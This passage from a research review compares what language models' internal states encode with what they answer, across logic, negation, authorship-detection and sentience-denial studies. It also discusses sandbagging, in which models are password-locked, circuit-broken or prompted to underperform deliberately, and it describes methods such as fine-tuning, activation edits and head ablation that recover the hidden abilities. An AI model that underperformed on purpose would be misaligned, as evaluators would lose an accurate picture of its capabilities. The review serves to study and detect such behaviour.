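| AUROC of a probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The smallest model's log-odds of "yes" were above zero for every question, by 4.6 standard deviations on average. The fitted threshold was 2.93, so an answer counted as "yes" only when "yes" was at least about 19 times as probable as "no". This threshold, fitted on other proof patterns, raised accuracy from 50.0% to 81.0%. That is about the best any threshold could achieve, because an AUROC of 0.887 corresponds to a maximum accuracy of roughly 80% if the scores follow two bell curves of equal width.

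Placing the threshold at the median also gave 81.0%, and it required no labels, only the knowledge that half the conclusions were valid. Dividing out the model's answer to an empty input gave only 55.9%, and the estimated bias changed a lot depending on which meaningless text the researchers used.

The probe classified 89.8% of the questions correctly, about nine points more than the best single cut-off on the log-odds. In the larger models this gap nearly disappeared.

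The 8-billion-parameter model's problem was instead that 113 of its 1,200 written replies contained neither "yes" nor "no". It got 93.7% of the others right. Comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" raised accuracy from 84.8% to 94.3%. Fitting a threshold gave 94.2%, so the gain came from no longer having to parse the replies.

Villuri and colleagues also tested few-shot prompting on the smallest model. Four worked examples moved its average log-odds from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and its accuracy rose to 81.9%. The AUROC rose only from 0.880 to 0.893, so most of the gain in accuracy came from a shift of the threshold rather than from the examples teaching the model logic. Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy further, to 90.2%, which is more than any threshold on the original log-odds could have achieved.

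Across 90 combinations of model, wording, answer words and option order, accuracy fell steadily as the log-odds moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93), while AUROC varied much less. But this pattern held only when the answer words had their usual meaning. When the prompt told the 4-billion-parameter model to answer "B" for a supported conclusion and "A" otherwise, its AUROC in one option order was 0.03, which means that it separated supported from unsupported conclusions almost perfectly but attached the wrong letters to them.

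The smallest model also answered "yes" every time when asked to check the final position of an ant moving around a grid. For paths of four to six moves, the AUROC was 0.538 for the log-odds and 0.581 for a probe. Both are close to the 0.5 expected from chance, so there was little information to recover and a better threshold would barely have helped. Someone who saw only the answers could not have distinguished this case from the logic questions.

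### A judgement that the answer does not express

The letter mix-up suggests that a model can make the right judgement but fail to put it in the required form. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* by keeping the case fixed and changing the instruction. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered questions on mathematics, science, trivia and general knowledge, then judged whether their own answers were correct. Jang and colleagues report averages over 14 combinations of model and dataset.

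When the researchers asked the models "Is the proposed answer correct?", the models' log-odds had an AUROC of 0.788 and a probe had 0.815. When they instead asked "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" and reversed the scoring to match, the AUROC fell to 0.665 for the log-odds and to 0.650 for the probe, which was not retrained on the new question.

A new probe trained on the negated question reached 0.805, so the information was still in the states, though the earlier figures alone would suggest that negation had damaged the judgement itself. The old probe's direction was slightly wrong. A probe trained on the ordinary question can't separate a correct answer from an upcoming "yes", because the two coincide there but not under the negated question.

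Qwen2.5-14B handled the negated question well on trivia, with an AUROC of 0.853 for its own log-odds. The old probe's AUROC was 0.174, far below chance, presumably because the probe was partly tracking the word the model was about to produce.

To remove that part, the researchers compared each case with itself. They took the state under one instruction and subtracted the state under another, and did this for many cases. Since the case is the same both times, the difference comes from the instruction. The differences varied mostly along a handful of directions, typically eight, which the paper calls the expression subspace. If the columns of a matrix E hold these directions, the adjusted probe is:

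w′ = w − EEᵀw

This subtracts from the probe's weights their components along the directions in E. Finding E requires no labels, although training the original probe does. The directions for negation came from other tasks, on whether one statement follows from another and whether a reply is safe, and the negated correctness question was not used to find E.

The table shows AUROCs for four instructions that the researchers had kept out of the estimate.

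| Instruction | Original probe | Adjusted probe | Probe trained on this instruction | Model's log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the answer is incorrect | 0.650 | 0.802 | 0.805 | 0.665 |
| Reply "no" if the answer is correct | 0.640 | 0.781 | 0.805 | 0.617 |
| Reply "false" if it is correct | 0.665 | 0.787 | 0.803 | 0.593 |
| Reply "0" if it is correct | 0.787 | 0.809 | 0.810 | 0.769 |

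The recovery was larger on other tasks. The original probe scored 0.480 on a negated question about whether a reply was safe, and the adjusted probe scored 0.891.

The form of the question began to affect the original type of probe's score late in the network. Halfway through the network, the probe scored between 0.781 and 0.786 whether the question was ordinary, negated, or set up so that "no" meant correct. Nine tenths of the way through, it scored 0.813 on the ordinary question and 0.632 on the negated one.

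Jang and colleagues also looked at cases where a model contradicted itself, for example by answering "yes" to both the ordinary question and its negation. This time they trained the probe on the model's own answers to the ordinary question instead of the true labels. When they applied the adjusted probe to states from the negated question, it ranked these contradictory cases in line with the model's ordinary answers, with an AUROC of 0.953. The model's answer to the ordinary question could therefore still be read from its states while it was giving the opposite judgement.

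Even after the repair, the models are not good judges of their own answers. The repair only returns the AUROC to about 0.80, its value before the negation, and the remaining errors are in the models' internal states as well as in their replies.

### Cues with the wrong sign

Laubrock asked models whether a German text had been written by a human or an AI, and found a fault that neither of these explanations covers well. In a pilot, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote messages in the style of a private group chat, and four commercial models then tried to tell these from messages that students had written. None of the four labelled more than 16% of the AI messages as AI with any of the five prompts. The two models that had written the messages recognised at most 7% and 14% of their own.

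Opus's confidence ratings ranked the messages with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.90, so the threshold was a large part of its problem. GPT-5.4-mini's ratings had an AUROC of 0.20 to 0.34, well below chance.

The main study used six open base models (4 to 12 billion parameters) and their post-trained versions. It used three sets of texts: 300 chat messages cut to 25 words, 103 passages from a local newspaper or AI imitations of it, and 238 textbook summaries. The table gives d′ for probes and for the models' own log-odds on the same plain prompt. A negative value means the model tended to rate human texts as more AI-like than AI texts.

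| Texts | Probe, median | Answers of the base models | Answers of the post-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 1.35 | −0.68 to −0.05 | −0.81 to 0.28 |
| Newspaper passages | 2.66 | −0.36 to 0.60 | −1.01 to 0.07 |
| Textbook summaries | 3.70 | −0.12 to 1.64 | −0.49 to 0.68 |

The lowest figure, −1.01 for Qwen3-8B on newspaper passages, corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.24. The threshold cannot cause this, so something about the texts themselves must make human texts tend to score higher for "AI" than AI texts do. Suppose a model's log-odds for "AI" are 1.2 and 0.9 for two human texts, and 0.4 and 0.1 for two AI texts. With a threshold of zero, it labels all four "AI" and gets half of them right. Subtracting 0.65 from every score puts the human texts at 0.55 and 0.25 and the AI texts at −0.25 and −0.55, which makes all four answers wrong. Whatever number is subtracted, the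 human texts still score higher than the AI texts, and accuracy never exceeds 50%.

Laubrock checked this reasoning by creating a bias on purpose, using prompts that put the share of AI-written texts at either 20% or 80%. The higher figure moved the answers towards "AI" in every comparison where they changed. It changed d′ by only 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction.

To find out what influenced the scores, Laubrock related them to 34 measurable properties of the chat messages. Most post-trained models gave higher "AI" scores to messages with long words, many nouns and adjectives, and low readability. This was the reverse of the actual pattern in these chats, where the students' messages had more adjectives and long words and the AI messages had more verbs and a more varied vocabulary. Laubrock suggests that the models may be applying an outdated picture of AI writing as stiff and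 formal, which is plausible but untested. The analysis is also correlational, and many of the properties tend to occur together.

The cues that indicate the right answer differ between kinds of text. A probe trained on the newspaper passages ranked the chats in reverse, with a d′ of about −0.5 in the models tested. A model that ranks texts in reverse may therefore be applying one fixed rule that works for some kinds of text and not others, rather than making a correct judgement and reporting its opposite.

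Post-training made the answers worse on average. With identical prompts, the post-trained model had a lower d′ than its base model in 14 of 18 comparisons, and the mean change was −0.34 (95% interval −0.56 to −0.11). The mean change barely varied across the three question wordings that Laubrock tried, but individual comparisons varied more, and only 8 of the 18 showed a drop with all three.

Two labelled examples made almost no difference, but sixteen reliably raised d′ in 8 of the 11 model versions tested on chats and in 4 of the 6 tested on textbook summaries. On chats, sixteen examples raised d′ from −0.21 to 0.48 for the base version of Gemma 3 4B and from −0.72 to −0.27 for the post-trained version. The examples could show the model which label goes with long words and which with verbs, but they can't have taught it to notice these features. Even with sixteen examples, the post-trained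 version still had a lower d′ than its base model in all five pairs that allowed a comparison.

### The opposite effect on negated statements

On another task, post-training improved judgements rather than making them worse. Laubrock gave the same models statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" and asked whether they were true. With 748 pairs of one true and one false statement, the highest possible d′ is 4.54.

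| Model | Probe, base model | Answers, base model | Answers, post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

A probe could tell from the activations of all six base models whether a statement was true. Four of the models made little use of this information in their answers, and post-training corrected this in all four. The figures for the two Gemma base models are uncertain because these models put less than a third of their probability on "True" and "False".

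A further probe suggests that the problem in Apertus and OLMo 2 was negation. Laubrock trained it on plain statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is in India", and then applied it to negated ones. In the base models, it generally ranked false negated statements above true ones, with a d′ of −1.43 for Apertus and −1.28 for OLMo 2. The direction it had learned apparently tracked whether the city and country belong together, regardless of the "not". After supervised fine-tuning, the stage of post-training in which a model learns to imitate example replies, the same kind of probe ranked the negated statements correctly.

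The fine-tuning data may explain why the same training helps here but hurts with authorship. Laubrock searched the data for OLMo 2 and Apertus and found over two thousand requests in each to judge whether a statement was true, but none to judge whether an AI had written a text. A separate training experiment, in which Laubrock added authorship labels, also suggests that the data is the reason. The search is weak evidence because it matched phrases and would miss requests worded in unexpected ways.

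### Word counts that do as well as probes

The authorship probes did much better than the models' answers, but a far simpler classifier did better still on the chats. Laubrock trained logistic regressions only on the frequencies of words and word pairs in a text. On the chats, the regressions reached a d′ of 1.73, compared with a median of 1.35 for the probes. On the newspaper passages and textbook summaries, the regressions' AUROC was at least 0.99. A probe on the average of the words' input vectors, before the first layer processes them, reached a d′ of 1.48 on the chats.

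Word counts contain no judgement about who wrote a text. If a classifier trained on them separates the classes as well as a probe does, the probe's success may show only that the text contains usable cues and that the model's states preserve enough of the text for a trained classifier to find them. States that preserved every word would let a probe learn any distinction that a classifier can learn from word counts, including distinctions that play no part in what the model does.

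The probes also had far more labels to learn from than the prompted models, so the gap on authorship may just be the usual gap between a trained classifier and a prompt, with the classifier taking its input from inside a language model. The decoding results don't rule this out, and Laubrock accepts that the findings concern the use of ordinary cues of wording and style.

The objection also applies to other tasks, to varying degrees. Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from their logic questions, leaving the model only the conclusion. A probe still scored 0.817, compared with 0.962 with the premises, so much of what the probe detected was how plausible the conclusion sounded. On false conclusions that used the same words in swapped roles, where plausibility is little help, the probe scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, and that gain looks like real checking of the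 logic.

The probes lost their advantage when the models wrote their own conclusions. Ten visible features of the 4-billion-parameter model's answers, such as length and completeness, predicted strict correctness with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for probes on its internal states.

Information clearly present in a model's states may have no bearing on its answer. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave five model versions multi-step arithmetic problems with a wrong result planted in an earlier step. A probe detected the planted error with an AUROC above 0.98 in every version. It still worked on whole problems held out of its training data, and its AUROC was above 0.91 on types of error it had not been trained on. But the probe's scores did not predict which planted errors would lead to a wrong final answer, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53.

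The probe was trained to detect errors, and one trained to predict failures might have done better. Even without a planted error, the models solved only 13 to 31% of the problems, so there were few correct answers for an error to spoil. Goel and colleagues claim only that the information can be decoded, not that it causes anything.

### Changing the states to see whether the answer moves

The best reply to the objection is to change a model's states and see what happens to its answer, a test with no equivalent for a word counter.

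Jang and colleagues added the probe's direction to the model's states three quarters of the way up the network. Adding one standard deviation of the states along that direction raised the log-odds of the answer meaning "correct" by 2.39. Adding the direction of a probe trained on shuffled labels raised them by 0.002, and adding a random direction raised them by 0.0001. So the model's later layers respond to the direction the probe found. The final verdicts changed less than the log-odds might suggest. Moving the states from one standard deviation below normal to one above increased the share of "correct" verdicts by 9.3 percentage points, presumably because the model usually favoured one answer too strongly for the shift to change it.

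The probe also scored higher after the model was asked whether the proposed answer was correct (0.812) than at the end of the answer itself (0.741). Stored wording alone would not obviously explain the rise.

Laubrock used activation patching to move states between two versions of a model. Both versions read the same prompt, and the program replaces the state at a chosen layer and position in one version with the state from the other. The rest of the computation then runs as usual. On textbook summaries, the base version of Apertus had a d′ of 0.43, and the version after supervised fine-tuning had a d′ of −0.04. The table shows the results of exchanging states at layer 16 of 32.

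| States exchanged | Fine-tuned model with base states | Base model with fine-tuned states |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.04 | 0.43 |
| Those of the text | −0.11 | 0.43 |
| Those of the question and answer cue after it | 0.41 | −0.42 |

Exchanging the states of the text between the two versions made almost no difference. Exchanging the states after the text restored the ranking in the fine-tuned model and destroyed it in the base model. This suggests that by the middle of the network, the versions differed in the information the question's states had taken from the text. In lower layers, the text's states accounted for part of the difference in Apertus, but not in OLMo 2. The −0.42 is worse than the result from either unpatched version, so a patched model can behave in ways that neither original does.

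The effect was larger for negated statements. Replacing the base Apertus model's states after the statement with those of the fine-tuned model raised d′ from −0.87 to 4.15, the maximum for the 300 pairs in that test. The same replacement in OLMo 2 raised d′ from 0.63 to 3.26.

These experiments are stronger evidence against the objection for truth than for authorship. Word counts from other statements could hardly reveal whether a new city is in India or China, so a probe that gets this right must be using information the model has computed or stored. For authorship, patching shows which states control the answer, but not that those states contain a correct judgement that the model fails to report. The authorship evidence is consistent with a model that has all the cues but relies on the wrong ones.

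### Denials of sentience

Probes can also test answers that people distrust for other reasons. Language models usually deny being sentient, but developers train them on how to talk about themselves, so the denial might not match what their internal states represent. Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, looked for such a mismatch in models with 0.6 to 120 billion parameters.

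The study used about 50 general questions, such as "Is it true that you have subjective experiences?", each asked about the model, language models in general and humans. Nobody knows the true answers for the first two groups, so the probes had to be trained on other questions with known answers, such as whether humans can get bruises.

A probe trained that way might only learn to predict the model's next word. To prevent this, Kaiser and Enderby repeated the training questions twice, once with an instruction to always answer "yes" and once with an instruction to always answer "no". They also added questions that they expected the models to answer with false denials, such as whether the model has information about making illegal drugs.

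In Qwen3-32B, the average probability of "yes" was 0.97 for questions about humans and 0.12 for questions about the model itself. The logistic regression probe gave 0.98 and 0.07, so it showed no hidden "yes" for questions about the model. When an instruction made the model answer "yes" to everything, the probe's average for the model's own sentience stayed below 0.25.

The same probe did flag other denials, giving a probability close to one that the true answer was "yes" when the model denied having knowledge about fraud or computer break-ins. This check is useful but not decisive, because the probe had already been trained on 100 questions about drugs, weapons and violent crime for which the researchers assumed the answer was "yes". It may partly have learned how to treat questions about forbidden knowledge.

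Two other kinds of probe gave less clear results. When the model was asked whether it is true that it does *not* have such experiences, it answered "yes", but both probes averaged below 0.5. That alone would hint at a concealed belief, but both probes were less accurate on questions with known answers, and neither flagged the denials about fraud and break-ins. One of them, which uses the difference between the average states, also rose from about 0.15 to 0.79 on the model's own sentience when the instruction forced a "yes", so it was largely following the output. Kaiser and Enderby have good grounds for trusting the logistic regression more, but their conclusion rests mainly on that one type of probe.

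The result concerns only whether the denials match the models' internal states. Kaiser and Enderby point out that a model could be truthful about its own sentience and still be wrong, because it may have no accurate knowledge of itself.

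## Whether training on labels reveals an ability or teaches it

Most of the comparisons so far are between a trained model and a different model that was prompted. For example, RoBERTa beat GPT-3 on the commonsense cases in ETHICS, which shows that a model can learn to predict these labels from the texts. This isn't evidence that GPT-3 could have made the same judgements, because RoBERTa may have learned the rule, or a shortcut to it, from thousands of labels that GPT-3 wasn't given.

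Fine-tuning the prompted model itself, as in the tests of Qwen3.8-27B with 500 labels, tests more directly whether the model already had the ability, but any improvement may still come from new learning. *Password-locked models*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, warns that fine-tuning can therefore overstate what a model could do beforehand. It suggests looking for training methods that limit new learning, such as applying LoRA only to the early layers.

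*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it answers well across the typical inputs for a task. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt gets it to do so, and a prompt is unreasonable if it supplies the capability itself. Asking a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not. The labels on ten acts carry at most ten bits, so including them in a prompt is much closer to asking for a professional translation than to supplying a dictionary. The definition doesn't cover abilities that appear only after fine-tuning, so it doesn't settle whether training on the 500 labels reveals an ability or teaches it.

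Researchers suspect that training revealed an existing ability if a few labels were enough, if training on one set of cases also improved the answers on others, and if random labels brought little gain, though all of these signs can be misleading.

### Measuring what the labels supplied

A complicated skill takes more information to specify than a handful of labels can contain. If a model has the skill after training on so few labels, it probably had most of it before. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a quantity measured in bits.

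The model goes through the training cases in order. Before it trains on each one, the experimenter records the cost of the correct label, which is −log₂ of the probability the model gave it. A label with a probability of 0.5 costs 1 bit, and one with a probability of 0.87 costs 0.2 bits. After training, the experimenter measures the average cost on new cases. The excess description length (EDL) is the sum of the differences:

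EDL = Σ_i (ℓ_i − L_test)

Here ℓ_i is the loss on label i just before the model trained on it, and L_test is the average loss on new cases at the end of training.

Suppose two models start by guessing, with a loss of 1 bit per yes/no label, and both reach 0.2 bits by the end of 1,000 labels. One stays at 1 bit for ten labels and then drops to 0.2, so its excess is 0.8 bits on each of those ten labels and its EDL is 8 bits, enough to pick one rule out of 256. The other improves steadily throughout, so its excess averages 0.4 bits over all 1,000 labels and its EDL is 400 bits. Both models have the same scores before and after training, but the slower one absorbed fifty times as much information from the labels.

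With random labels, the expected EDL is zero. The model may memorise the training labels, but this does not help it predict new ones.

A single label can sometimes settle which rule applies. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to 16 rules, and only one of them would label a certain act "yes". A "yes" then has a probability of 1/16, so it carries four bits and rules out the other 15 rules. The ten-bit limit on ten labels still holds, because it applies on average and the much more likely "no" would carry only 0.09 bits. Donoway and colleagues use a similar argument to explain why very little fine-tuning can improve a model dramatically if the right rule is among a few it already has.

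When examples only select an ability the model already has, most of the gain should come early. If the model must instead learn a new skill with, for example, 20 equally common parts, it takes about 72 random examples on average to cover them all, and the model cannot answer reliably until then. Donoway and colleagues therefore predict that learning a skill with many separate parts includes a phase in which each additional label helps more than the one before.

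An early gain can also come from learning the format. A model quickly learns to reply "yes" or "no", which lowers the loss on every label without improving its judgement. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the answer tokens. This only partly solves the problem on yes/no tasks, because a few labels can also correct a misplaced threshold between "yes" and "no".

A few labels can also teach a model something new if the thing to be learned is simple. Ten labelled emails may be enough for a classifier to learn that spam contains the word "free". EDL also depends on the training method, so the same model and labels can give different numbers of bits. The paper supports its account with proofs and toy models, not with measurements of language models.

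### Abilities hidden behind a password

Testing these signs requires a model known to have the ability. To create models with a known but hidden ability, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models with about seven billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password.

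On tasks with long answers, such as writing programs and solving mathematics problems, fine-tuning on a single good answer often recovered most of the hidden performance. Training on 512 answers was not much better than training on four. But on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, recovery took a few hundred answers.

Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full written solution is more informative than a single answer letter, and harder to memorise. A choice among four letters carries at most two bits on average, and a yes/no label at most one. A model that needs several hundred yes/no labels may therefore have had the ability already, so the 500 labels used on Qwen could have either revealed the ability or taught it.

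In these models, training on one area of mathematics unlocked the others, even when each area had its own password. On the multiple-choice questions, training on one group of subjects usually improved answers on the rest, by varying amounts. Learning one subject would not normally improve answers in an unrelated one, so the gain probably came from undoing a lock that the subjects shared.

The team also trained the locked models on the weak model's poor answers, and accuracy rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Those answers are unlikely to have taught the skill, so the training had probably weakened the lock. A gain from bad labels can therefore be a sign that the model already had the ability.

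If training on random labels produces only a small gain, the gain from correct labels probably came from more than practice with the format. This doesn't show whether training revealed an ability or taught it, because the model would need correct labels either to learn a new rule or to select which of its existing rules to apply.

### Few-shot prompting and fine-tuning on hidden abilities

Greenblatt and colleagues report that few-shot prompting sometimes failed to restore the locked models' performance on MMLU, whereas fine-tuning usually restored it. This is partly a result of how the models were locked. The MMLU prompts used to lock them already contained one correctly answered question, so the models had learned to do badly even after seeing a good example.

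*The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 benchmark by Hofstätter and colleagues, compared ways of recovering hidden abilities from password-locked models and from "circuit-broken" ones, which are trained further so that their internal states, as well as their answers, differ when the password is missing. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that prompting and fine-tuning could both recover these abilities in the benchmark, though only fine-tuning worked for writing code, and that adding a vector to the models' internal states failed.

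Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) retested the benchmark's released models in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*. They also tested ordinary models prompted to answer incorrectly. The table shows accuracy, measured on MMLU for the ordinary models. The fine-tuning scores are averages of five runs.

| Model | How the ability is hidden | Five examples in the prompt | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
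|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | Prompt | 15.6% | 64.9% | 68.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | Prompt | 73.0% | 57.1% | 63.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Prompt | 51.3% | 60.1% | 62.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Prompt | 20.0% | 74.5% | – |
| Mistral, base | Password | 57.8% | 39.2% | 28.2% |
| Mistral, instruction-trained | Password | 51.4% | 21.5% | 17.8% |
| Mistral, base | Circuit breaking | 26.8% | 55.2% | 58.4% |
| Mistral, instruction-trained | Circuit breaking | 28.1% | 34.0% | 29.4% |

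Neither few-shot prompting nor fine-tuning is reliably better. Prompting with five examples scored higher than fine-tuning on the password-locked models and Qwen3-32B, but more than 50 points lower than LoRA on Llama. The models with the incorrect-answer prompt were fine-tuned on only four correct answers. If the password-locked models were fine-tuned on equally few, their low scores are consistent with Greenblatt and colleagues' finding that multiple-choice questions required a few hundred.

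The results also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 19 points for full fine-tuning on Qwen3-32B. One failed attempt with either method is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

With five examples, Mistral-24B got 15.6% of the MMLU questions right and only 6.4% on a school science test, when guessing would get about 25% on either. A model can't score so far below chance unless something in it distinguishes the correct answer from the others.

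### Gains in models with nothing to hide

Researchers build locked models mainly to study sandbagging, in which a model scores lower on a test than it could, strategically or because someone trained or told it to. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team hid abilities in some of five models and another team tried to work out which ones. Training on a single correct demonstration restored full performance in every sandbagging model.

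Training also improved some of the honest models, and the investigators classified only two of the five models correctly even when they were allowed to train them. A rapid gain may mean only that a model had been misreading the format. It shows that the earlier score understated what the model can do, but not that the ability was deliberately hidden.

Taylor and colleagues also found that training models on tasks they already performed normally did not restore their hidden abilities. In Greenblatt and colleagues' transfer tests, the training tasks were locked too, so training on them could affect the lock itself. A lack of transfer is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

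### Recovering an ability by editing the model

Some edits to a model's internal states are too simple to teach it much, so a large gain from such an edit is stronger evidence that the model already had the ability.

Le and colleagues ran locked models on the same questions with and without the password and recorded their states. The difference between the two average states gives a direction, v. The edit sets each state's position along v to its average value with the password, t, and leaves the rest of the state alone:

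h′ = h − (h · v)v + tv

The edit uses the same value of t for every question, so it can't supply individual answers. In eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, it recovered 94 to 101% of the accuracy lost without the password, about as much as fine-tuning did. Two to five pairs of recorded states were enough to find the direction. A random direction recovered almost none of the lost accuracy.

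Accuracy depends on the size of the edit. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the average position along v was −28 without the password and 68 with it. Accuracy stayed low until the edited position reached about 30, then rose sharply. Setting the position to zero recovered only 26% of the gap. This may be why earlier attempts to steer locked models failed, since a slightly weak edit can make it look as if there is nothing to recover.

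The edit recovered 99% and 94% of the gap on two password-locked Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*, but only 44% on a Gemma model. It failed on circuit-broken models, whose later layers disrupted the edited states again.

Niyigaba and colleagues instead switched off some of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information between token positions. They chose heads whose activity became less closely linked to that of related heads when the model was answering incorrectly on purpose. On MMLU, this raised Mistral-24B's accuracy from 24.3% to 53.0% and Qwen3-32B's from 27.3% to 64.8%. Switching off random heads left both near their original scores. When the prompt asked for honest answers, switching off the chosen heads lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 points in any of the four models tested.

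Both methods start by comparing the model doing well with the same model doing badly. Le and colleagues got the good answers by using the password or an honest prompt. Niyigaba and colleagues did not need the password for the locked models. They started the model's reply with a phrase that committed it to answering correctly, which by itself recovered part of the ability. If a model simply judges badly, there may be no known prompt that makes it judge well, and so no better state for these methods to copy.

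### How closely planted failures resemble natural ones

Abilities hidden on purpose are probably easier to recover than those that go unused for other reasons. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models to do the task well whenever the password was present, which may have made the good answers unusually easy to elicit. They expect models that fail for ordinary reasons to need more examples, so they consider their results more informative about deliberate sandbagging.

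How a lock is made also affects what it takes to remove it. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained very small models with a lock from the start, instead of adding it later, unlocking them took two to four times as much data. Le and colleagues found that prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding certain answers, each hid abilities along a different direction, and that an edit that undid one kind of lock did not undo the others.

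A password lock can be a simple check for a phrase, whereas an ordinary failure may depend on the whole context. Experiments with such locks mostly show how fast a hidden ability comes back. To interpret a gain from 500 labels, an evaluator would also need to know how fast a similar model without the ability would learn the task.

### Two thousand labels on who wrote a text

Laubrock tested how training affects a failure that nobody had planted, poor judgements of whether a human or an AI wrote a German text. The experiment used LoRA to fine-tune the base OLMo 2 7B model in five setups, with three runs of each. Every run included the same 20,000 ordinary conversations. Four of the five setups added 1,994 labelled news texts, half from an Austrian newspaper's website and half written by two AI models.

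In one version, the labels correctly identified each text as human or AI. In another, they followed a stereotype. The more formal half of the human texts and of the AI texts were labelled "AI" and the rest "human", so exactly half the labels were correct. A third version had random labels, and a fourth had labels for an unrelated question, whether the text was about politics, business or society. The table gives d′ for the models' answers about authorship.

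| Test texts | No added labels | Correct | Stereotyped | Random | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New texts from the same news sources | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Local newspaper passages | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.35 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.32 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.21 | 0.04 |

Training on random labels taught the model the answer format. It raised the model's answer mass to nearly 1, compared with 0.65 to 0.76 for the versions trained without authorship labels, but hardly improved its ranking of the texts. Random labels are therefore a better baseline than no labels. Compared with random labels, correct labels raised d′ by 2.23 on the newspaper passages and 1.36 on the textbook summaries, but lowered it by 0.36 on the chats. Training on the unrelated question made no clear difference on any of these three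 sets.

Testing only the newspaper passages and textbook summaries would have shown strong transfer, since other AI models had written the AI texts in both sets, while testing only the chats would have suggested that training made the model worse. The earlier probes had shown that cues that mark AI writing in news can point the wrong way in chats. Word-frequency classifiers trained on similar news made the same mistake, with a d′ of −0.53 on the chats. Shared cues can produce transfer whether the model already had a rule or had just learned it.

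A wrong rule can also transfer. Training on the stereotyped labels raised d′ on the textbook summaries by 0.29 compared with training on random labels (95% interval 0.11 to 0.49), even though the stereotyped labels contained no information about who had written the training texts. The AI summaries in that set happened to be more formal than the human ones, so the stereotype helped to tell them apart.

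Laubrock also checked whether the correct labels had made the model use something it already represented. A probe trained to recognise AI-written news from the original base model's states scored each chat. These scores correlated at 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, but at only 0.04 with the answers of those trained on random labels. Scores from word frequencies correlated at 0.32 with the answers of the correctly trained models, and added almost nothing after accounting for the probe's scores.

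The base model therefore seems to have already had the relevant features of AI-written news, and the labels taught it to base its answers on them. Those features were the wrong ones for chats, where the fine-tuned models' answers had a d′ of −0.58. A probe trained on the chats still separated human from AI messages in those models, with a d′ of 1.32.

The experiment shows that about 2,000 labels can determine which features a model uses, but it doesn't explain why the official post-training of OLMo 2 made its authorship judgements worse on the newspaper passages and textbook summaries. Training on the 20,000 conversations alone, about 2% of the original set, did not reproduce that decline.
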